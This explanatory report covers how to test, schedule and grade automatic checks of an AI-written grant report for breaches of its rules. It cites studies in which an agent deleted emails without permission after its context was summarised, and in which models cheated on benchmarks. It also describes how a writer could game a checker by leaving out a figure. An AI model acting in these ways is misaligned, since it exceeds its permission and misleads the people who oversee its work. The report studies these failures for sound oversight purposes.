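By analogy, a wrong income limit should be easier to find than a replaced objective, which shows mainly in the reasons a section gives.

That study is mainly about decision models, which choose between fixed verdicts and give a probability for each instead of writing an answer. They are much cheaper than GPT-6 Sol, but the best of the five, from Perplexity, missed 45% of the contradictions in these documents, and the others missed 49% to 81%. Passing uncertain cases from one decision model to another helped with factual errors but not with internal contradictions.

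The authority also can't rely on a judge's confidence to select cases for human review. Across all the types of error in the study, GPT-6 Sol reported at least 90% confidence in 69% of its wrong verdicts. A person who reviewed only the verdicts below that confidence level would miss most of the mistakes.

Two checkers can help estimate how many breaches remain. Suppose one finds ten real breaches, the other finds eight, and five are on both lists. The second checker found half of the first one's breaches, which suggests that its recall is 50% and that there are 8 / 0.5 = 16 breaches in total. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. But if both checkers tend to miss the same breaches, the estimate will be too low. Liu and colleagues found such an overlap on internal contradictions, where GPT-6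 Sol and the Perplexity model both got wrong half of the cases that at least one of them got wrong.

### Why natural breaches may be harder to find

Planted breaches can be too easy. GPT-6 Sol found 93% of the contradictions that the *ContraDoc* researchers had inserted as extra sentences, but only 53% of those that replaced an original sentence. An insertion leaves the original statement in the document, so the two can be compared directly. A replacement removes it, and the contradiction has to be inferred from what remains. (The researchers used automatic measures to choose between inserting and replacing, so the sentences may also have differed in other ways.)

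The Millbrook section resembles a replacement, because it gives the limit as £28,000 and never mentions the correct figure of £24,000. If a tester added a sentence about £28,000 but left the correct limit in the same section, the error would be much more obvious.

A natural breach also tends to be consistent with the text around it. A model that adopts £28,000 counts the households below that figure, calculates the share from the count and bases the verdict on the share. If a tester changes only the limit, the old count remains, and the checker may detect the mismatch without consulting D1. The test then counts this as a success, although the checker might have missed the natural version. The tester should therefore also change every later figure that the error would have affected.

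Testing a checker on natural errors avoids this problem, but nobody has a complete list of those errors. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) describes WikiCollide, a dataset of 955 facts from Wikipedia. People confirmed that 331 of them contradict something elsewhere in the encyclopaedia. Numerical discrepancies account for 54.7% of these contradictions, and 42% of those discrepancies are differences of a single unit. Another 10.6% of the contradictions involve different definitions or interpretations of the same term, as in the breach of D1 at Millbrook. A realistic test for the heating report should therefore include small changes, such as reading "fewer than 50 homes" as "up to 50", as well as obvious ones.

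The researchers' own system, CLAIRE, was the best automatic system on WikiCollide. It searches Wikipedia for conflicting evidence and scores each fact for inconsistency. An inconsistent fact scored higher than a consistent one 75.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The reported accuracy and F1 on the test half of the dataset imply that CLAIRE found about 168 of 196 inconsistent facts, a recall of 86%, and wrongly flagged about 119 of 282 consistent ones.

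That recall is probably too high. The annotators worked from evidence that CLAIRE had collected, so if it failed to retrieve a contradiction, they could easily have labeled the fact consistent, and the miss would not lower the measured recall. Planted breaches give the tester an answer key that doesn't depend on any checker.

Semnani and colleagues ran CLAIRE on 700 facts drawn at random from Wikipedia to estimate how common contradictions are. It flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed 23 of them. Because CLAIRE can miss contradictions, the researchers report the resulting 3.3% as a lower bound. If its recall on these facts were 55%, a figure borrowed here only for illustration, the true number would be about 42, or 6%.

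The same two tests show why the controls need to be difficult. In the random sample, CLAIRE wrongly flagged 21 of about 680 facts, or 3%. In the WikiCollide test half, it wrongly flagged 42% of the consistent facts, all of which an earlier filter had selected as likely to be inconsistent. The settings may also have differed between the two tests, but a checker tested only on plainly correct sections could seem far more precise than it is. Typical causes of CLAIRE's false alarms included rounded numbers, facts from different periods, and one person's belief being mistaken for a claim by the article. The landlord's £28,000 limit in the control for application 12 tests for the last of these errors.

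People can find more errors by checking a tool's reports than by searching by hand alone. In a study by Semnani and colleagues, eight experienced Wikipedia editors did two half-hour tasks and found 64.7% more inconsistencies with CLAIRE than with search engines and other tools of their choice. But a reviewer can wrongly dismiss correct reports. If a model judge finds 80% of the planted breaches and the reviewer accepts 90% of its correct reports, the whole procedure finds only 72% of the breaches, so the authority should measure recall after the reviewer's decision.

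It can also add each natural breach it confirms to the next test. The Millbrook section has realistic wording and consistent figures, and a reviewer has already established what is wrong with it. A test made only of such sections would overstate recall, though, because it would include only breaches that somebody had already found.

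## Using the checks during writing and in the final verdict

The authority can run the checker on each section as soon as the model has written it, after every few sections, or only once the report is finished.

### When to check

Suppose the model starts to use £28,000 in section 12 and never returns to £24,000. If the checker catches the change at the first opportunity, the three schedules compare as follows:

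| Schedule | Change found after section | Sections to rewrite | Times someone reads the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every section | 12 | 1 | 40 |
| After every tenth section | 20 | 9 | 4 |
| Only at the end | 40 | 29 | 1 |

All three run the same 200 clause checks on the first draft, so early checking needs hardly any extra computation. Its main drawback is that it interrupts the writing.

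If drift is equally likely to start in any section, a check after every *k* sections finds it when (*k* + 1)/2 sections are affected, on average. Let *c* be the time a person spends on each set of results, *d* the time to rewrite a section, and *p* the chance that drift starts in a given section. The average cost per section is then

*c*/*k* + *pd*(*k* + 1)/2

which is lowest when *k* = √(2*c*/(*pd*)). With invented values of 5 minutes, 10 minutes and 2%, that is about every seven sections. If a program reads the results and calls a person only when it finds something, *c* is close to zero and the best choice is to check every section. The calculation assumes that errors last until someone corrects them. A slip affects one section whenever the authority finds it, so early checks save no rewriting.

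In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) modelled the same trade-off for agents that carry out computer tasks. In their experiment, 48 people supervised agents and repaired the agents' mistakes, sometimes checking along the way and sometimes only at the end. Checking along the way cut completion time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 preferred it. The saving could be smaller for the heating report, because a wrong verdict on application 12 needn't affect application 13, whereas one wrong click can ruin every later step of a computer task.

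It may be better to trigger checks by events in the task than to run them at regular intervals. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) found that fixed-interval checks cost more than event-triggered ones and were less accurate on one of two benchmarks. Useful triggers for the heating report would be the first small rural project, any share between 40% and 60%, and every update of a running summary.

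*SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) reports a less favourable result for constant checking. A coding agent solved 75.5% of tasks without a verifier. When a verifier chose among three candidate actions at every step, the agent solved 76.2%, at 2.16 times the cost. But much of that cost came from generating the candidates, which a clause check doesn't require.

Some problems are easiest to fix before writing begins. *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result* (2026), a study of AI agents that run wind simulations, recommends inspecting settings and fixed conditions before the calculation starts. The equivalent here is to settle what "homes served" means in advance. One question to the authority is enough then, but a late answer could require changes to all 40 sections.

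A final check is necessary even if every section has passed. *OneDayAgent* (2026), a system for long tasks, checks the whole deliverable again after combining the parts, because a system can lose track of early constraints even when it completes every subtask. If the check finds a fault, the system repairs that part and checks again. In the heating report, the executive summary and the ranking for the panel don't exist until the end, and a repair to one section can damage text that was correct.

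### Repairing a section before it enters the record

An early check limits the spread of an error only if the system repairs the section before later ones use it. *ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a story-writing system built on this principle. The system keeps fixed commitments, such as the rules of the story's world, separate from a changing record of events. For each scene, it lists what must already be true, what must change and what must not happen. It checks the draft against these lists, rewrites the sentences that violate them, and adds the scene to the record only if no blocking violation remains. It also checks more thoroughly where it finds strong signs of uncertainty, similar to the entropy warning discussed earlier.

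The researchers tested it on 20 stories for each model and length, using the checker that had found 55% of planted errors in its own validation. For stories with a target of 3,000 words, these are the average contradictions per 10,000 words:

| Model | Written directly | With DOME, an earlier memory-based method | With ConWriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.166 | 0.855 | 0.035 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.066 | 0.697 | 0.134 |
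| GPT-5.4-nano | 0 | 0.129 | 0 |

The paper reports a 79% reduction for Qwen3.5-Plus, but the figures imply that each set of 20 stories contained only one contradiction. That contradiction was apparently in a story of about 3,000 words without ConWriter and one of about 14,000 words with it. The result for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which went from several contradictions to one, is better evidence. DOME's results show that keeping a memory of earlier text doesn't reliably make a story more consistent.

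The system also needs a rule for sections it can't repair. ConWriter rejects a scene that still fails after a set number of attempts. *Deep Academic Survey* (2026), a system that writes literature reviews, allows six attempts at each paragraph and may then keep the latest version if only "nonfatal" problems remain. Fatal problems are structural faults and errors that stop the document from compiling. Under this kind of rule, the Millbrook section would go into the report with its wrong income limit, unless the authority had classed a breach of D1 as fatal.

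### How safeguards can preserve an error

The simplest safeguard is to restate the clauses before each section. This keeps the wording close to where it applies, but the model may repeat a clause and then fail to follow it, as happened with the checklists in Kruthof's study. A restated rule can also conflict with other text in the prompt, such as a summary that describes the task differently.

A table of past decisions can turn an early mistake into a precedent. If it records that application 11 had a 50% share, a 60% threshold and a panel verdict, the model may treat application 29 the same way, and the two sections will be consistent but wrong. *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (2026) describes a system that answers related questions one after another, so that the accumulated history keeps terms and figures consistent, but this would also carry a wrong figure forward. The system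 lets a person correct the results at three points before the next stage uses them, and *FundingClaw* offers a similar pause between stages. For the heating report, it is safer to record only facts about applications in the table and take the thresholds from the original clauses every time.

Sending the checker's findings back to the writer creates a different problem, because the writer can then pass the check without fixing the error. *Retrieval as Reasoning* (2026) describes an "Error Book" for a system that compiles source material into linked pages. After each batch, the system traces errors to their causes and adds rules against them to the next prompt. It closes an entry once the error no longer appears. If the heating report's checker looked only for wrong income limits, the writer could pass by leaving out the limit and reporting "66 low-income households". A system like this one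 would then close the entry, although the count was still wrong.

*SWE-VERIFIER* also found that telling a coding agent about its verifier, and asking for varied proposals, changed how the agent worked. This is a reason to keep some checks hidden from the writer, though it isn't evidence of deliberate evasion. The authority could return findings about stated limits during writing and save the calculation from the application data for the final review. If results improve on the visible checks but not on the hidden ones, the writer has learned to satisfy the checker without following the clauses any better.

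### Rules lost in summarised context

Summaries are the greatest risk to exceptions, and two studies from 2026 measured how often summaries of long sessions drop rules. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent based on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. The agent deleted nothing before its session was summarised, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 of 100 sessions. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had left out the instruction, and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it. Restating the instruction immediately after the summary reduced the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 to 13.

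The researchers then placed single instructions in histories of about 100,000 tokens and tested several ways of shortening them. On average, 17% of the instructions survived. That average includes two methods that don't use a language model to write a summary, and these kept almost nothing. They also built many of the histories by joining separate conversations on similar topics, so a summariser might have treated an early instruction as part of a finished conversation. But even with real instructions in continuous coding sessions, no method kept more than 28.6%.

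Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested stronger models on long programming tasks. The task prompt contained three rules against cheating, including a ban on internet access. The summarising prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, yet the summaries often left them out:

| Model | Rules missing from a summary, on average (out of three) |
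|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 |

On average, 0.92 rules were missing from the first summary and 1.93 from the tenth. Each summary builds on the one before, so a rule lost from one stays missing from later ones. Part of the increase may be because models that need more summaries contribute more of the later ones.

Scores for the finished task did not reveal these losses. Changing how often the system summarised the context made little difference to the performance of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The study also did not show that losing the rules caused cheating, since the observed cheating began before the first summary.

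In 44 real coding sessions, summaries kept 81% of users' constraints, compared with the 17% above. They dropped 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. E1 resembles the last two groups because it limits how the writer applies another rule, rather than specifying a feature of the finished report.

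Salle and colleagues suggest that agents recover most lost information by rereading their files, but rereading doesn't help with a rule that existed only in the conversation. The heating authority can therefore store the clauses in a file and insert their exact words before every section. Wang and colleagues tested a similar method, in which a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, collected the user's instructions in a separate list and attached it to each summary. The list contained 90% to 95% of the instructions, and compliance on questions with two possible answers rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. That model reads only the user's messages, so its list, unlike the reviewer's, would miss any clause that the writing model introduced in the report's opening.

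### Judging a task before it is finished

If a model judge could recognise a faulty summary, the authority could stop the error before it reached the next section. *MemoryRewardBench* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on this kind of judgement. For each of 2,400 pairs, the judge was given the original material (8,000 to 128,000 tokens), two records of a model's intermediate states, and both final results, and had to choose the better record.

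A third of the pairs came from long-form writing tasks. For most of these, the researchers had a capable model check each block of a text against every constraint, and they used the text as the good example only if it met them all. They produced the bad example by altering or dropping constraints during generation. Other pairs came from long conversations in which a system called Mem0 kept a running summary. In some of these pairs, both summaries led to the right answer, but one had skipped updates.

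| Judge | Long-form writing | Skipped updates, right answer | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.1% | 45.9% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.0% | 45.3% | 71.6% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 78.8% | 42.8% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63.3% | 41.5% | 57.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.4% | 32.7% | 38.2% |

Guessing would score 50%, although the researchers also counted unreadable answers as wrong. The best judge did well on written text, but all 13 judges scored below 50% when a summary was incomplete and the answer happened to be right. They may have shared a preference for the wrong summaries, or some pairs may not have had a clearly better summary. Either way, these judges would be a poor safeguard against a summary that had lost E1 before any decisive case arose, whereas an exact comparison with the clause list doesn't need such a judgement.

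Judges also became more accurate as the instructions included more constraints, but only up to about a quarter of the full set. After that, accuracy levelled off or fell, which supports checking one clause at a time. When both outcomes were correct, judges tended to favour whichever record came first. The percentages don't predict how a current model would do on the heating report, because the newest judges tested are from late 2025 and choosing between two versions is a different task from finding a breach in one.

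### Training on feedback for each step

Feedback on intermediate steps can also change the writing model itself. Ping, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *LongDPO*, trained two small models in this way:

1. The model writes a text in up to four steps and produces four candidate passages at each step.
2. Llama 3.1 70B scores each candidate from 1 to 5 on seven principles and averages the scores.
3. A store of facts from earlier passages rules out candidates that contradict them.
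4. The best remaining candidate becomes the preferred passage, and a random one becomes the rejected passage.
5. If the preferred passage scores 2.5 or less, the model rewrites it using criticism from the judge.

Training then makes the preferred passages more probable and the rejected ones less so. For each pair it minimises

L = −log σ(β(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

where *r* is the logarithm of a passage's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the original model, given the request and the text so far. The preferred passage has *r*₁ and the rejected one *r*₂. The function σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the original.

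Ping and colleagues tested the models on *LongGenBench*, the benchmark of diaries, menus and building plans described earlier. These are the results for the 32,000-token version:

| Model | Sections completed | Instructions followed in the sections written | Instructions followed in the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongWriter-Llama | 34.5% | 33.6% | 10.0% |
| The same after LongDPO | 68.4% | 33.7% | 22.2% |
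| LongWriter-Qwen | 58.7% | 33.6% | 18.9% |
| The same after LongDPO | 85.0% | 29.9% | 24.3% |

The last column improved because the models wrote more of the required sections. In the sections they wrote, adherence hardly changed for one model and fell for the other. On the shorter version of the test, scores rose modestly, from 22.6% to 27.6% and from 31.4% to 33.1%. GPT-4o's quality scores on another benchmark rose by about three points out of 100 for both models, so judging by quality alone, they would have seemed to improve steadily.

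The training method rewards the average of seven scores, which can hide one low score. Its store of facts, like a table of past decisions, can preserve an early mistake. If an early passage wrongly sets the income limit at £28,000, the store could rule out a later passage that correctly uses £24,000. The judge compares new facts with its own general knowledge, but that knowledge doesn't include the limit this authority chose.

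### Declared amendments and silent changes

When the report is finished, the reviewer first has to decide which departures from the opening are breaches, since some changes are reasonable. *Spark-to-Paper* (2026), a system that writes research papers, revisits early decisions because later evidence can make them inappropriate. Penalizing every change would encourage a writer to keep a rule it had good reason to revise.

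A declared amendment should state the old clause, the new clause, the reason for the change, the section from which the new clause applies, and what happens to earlier verdicts. "Using the updated limit of £28,000" in section 34 doesn't qualify, because it leaves out the rule it replaces and the consequences for the first 33 applications. The fault lies in failing to disclose the change, as in the clinical trials that *COMPare* examined.

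The reviewer adds a valid amendment to the clause list as a new entry with its own scope. If an amendment in the report raises the limit from £24,000 to £25,000 starting at section 20, the reviewer checks sections 1 to 19 against the old limit and the rest against the new one, then calculates which of the first 19 verdicts the new limit would reverse. The authority can then decide whether to apply one limit to everyone.

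A declaration also has to come from someone entitled to make the change. Wang and colleagues treat a user's constraint as binding until it is revised or revoked, or its scope ends. If the authority set the £24,000 limit, the model may propose a different one but can't adopt it on its own. If the model introduced the limit in its own opening, a full explanation may be enough to change it.

### Grading the breaches

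A person should confirm each reported breach and then work out what would change if the section followed the clause. A breach may affect an outcome, such as a verdict, a ranking or a grant condition, or only the reasons given for it. For example, the section on application 3 uses the wrong threshold but reaches the right verdict, so correcting one sentence is enough. The correction still matters because a later revision of the survey could bring the project's share down to 50%, where the choice of threshold could change the verdict.

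Breaches that together change a verdict, like those of D1 and T1 at Millbrook, need a joint grade. A reviewer who graded them separately might conclude that neither mattered.

The authority should also choose which clauses may never fail before anyone knows which ones the report has broken. It can do this by removing each clause in turn and recalculating the verdicts. In the heating report, D1, T1, E1, T2 and R1 can each change who receives money, so the authority might make all five critical. O1 depends more on judgement, so a breach could instead require a senior reviewer to look at the affected conditions and rankings.

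### An average or a critical clause

Suppose the report applies the 60% threshold in all eight small rural sections and makes no other mistakes. It passes 192 of the 200 clause checks, or 96%, even though it fails E1 in all eight places where E1 applies.

| Rule for combining results | Result |
|---|---|
| At least 95% of all checks must pass | 96%, so the report passes |
| The average of the six clause rates must be at least 95% | 83%, so the report fails |
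| Any confirmed breach of a critical clause fails the report | E1 fails, so the report fails |

The first rule allows occasional errors and gives a stable figure for comparing writing systems. Here it lets through three wrong verdicts that affect 103 homes. Applications 11 and 29 go to the panel instead of receiving £153,500 between them, and application 23 is rejected without the panel hearing it should have had. The second rule detects the problem because it gives E1 as much weight as D1, but a figure of 83% doesn't identify the clause that failed. It would also pass a report that used E1 correctly in only six of the eight sections, because the average would be 95.8%.

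The critical-clause rule catches all of these failures, but it is strict. If a model had an independent 99.5% chance of passing each check, only 37% of its 200-check reports would contain no breach. A report with one small slip fails, just like a report with 40 errors. Failure should therefore mean only that the authority can't issue the report until someone has corrected and rechecked it.

False alarms are another drawback of the strict rule. At the 2% false-alarm rate used earlier, a flawless report would have a 98% chance of at least one false alarm in 200 checks, so a person has to confirm a breach before it can fail the document. The strict rule also doesn't account for breaches that the checker misses, so the verdict should include the checker's test results and the correction for missed breaches.

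The authority can use the critical-clause rule to decide whether to issue this report, and the rates for each clause to track the writing system over time.

### The form of verdict

This is the completed form for the report that ignored E1, with invented test results for the checker:

| Entry | Finding |
|---|---|
| Document | Heating-grant report, final version; all 40 assessments present |
| Clause list | O1, D1, T1, E1, T2, R1; fixed before the review, no late additions |
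| Critical clauses | D1, T1, E1, T2, R1 |
| Declared amendments | None |
| Clauses followed | O1 40/40, D1 40/40, T1 32/32, **E1 0/8**, T2 40/40, R1 40/40 |
| Sections where the reviewer couldn't tell | None |
| Pattern | Silent loss of E1 from its first applicable section (3) to its last (38) |
| Outcomes changed | Applications 11 and 29: panel instead of fund; application 23: reject instead of panel |
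| Reasons changed | Applications 3, 8, 16, 20 and 38: wrong threshold, correct verdict |
| Test of the checker | Found 19 of 20 planted breaches of E1 and 92 of 100 of the other clauses; a person confirmed all eight reports |
| Breaches probably missed | Fewer than one, if the test breaches resemble real ones |
| Factual errors | None found against the application data |
| **Adherence verdict** | **Fail: critical clause E1. Do not issue.** |
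| Corrections required | Apply the 40% threshold in all eight sections, correct three verdicts, then repeat all 200 checks on the new version |
| **Quality review (separate)** | **Good: clear, well organised and consistent in style. No effect on the adherence verdict.** |
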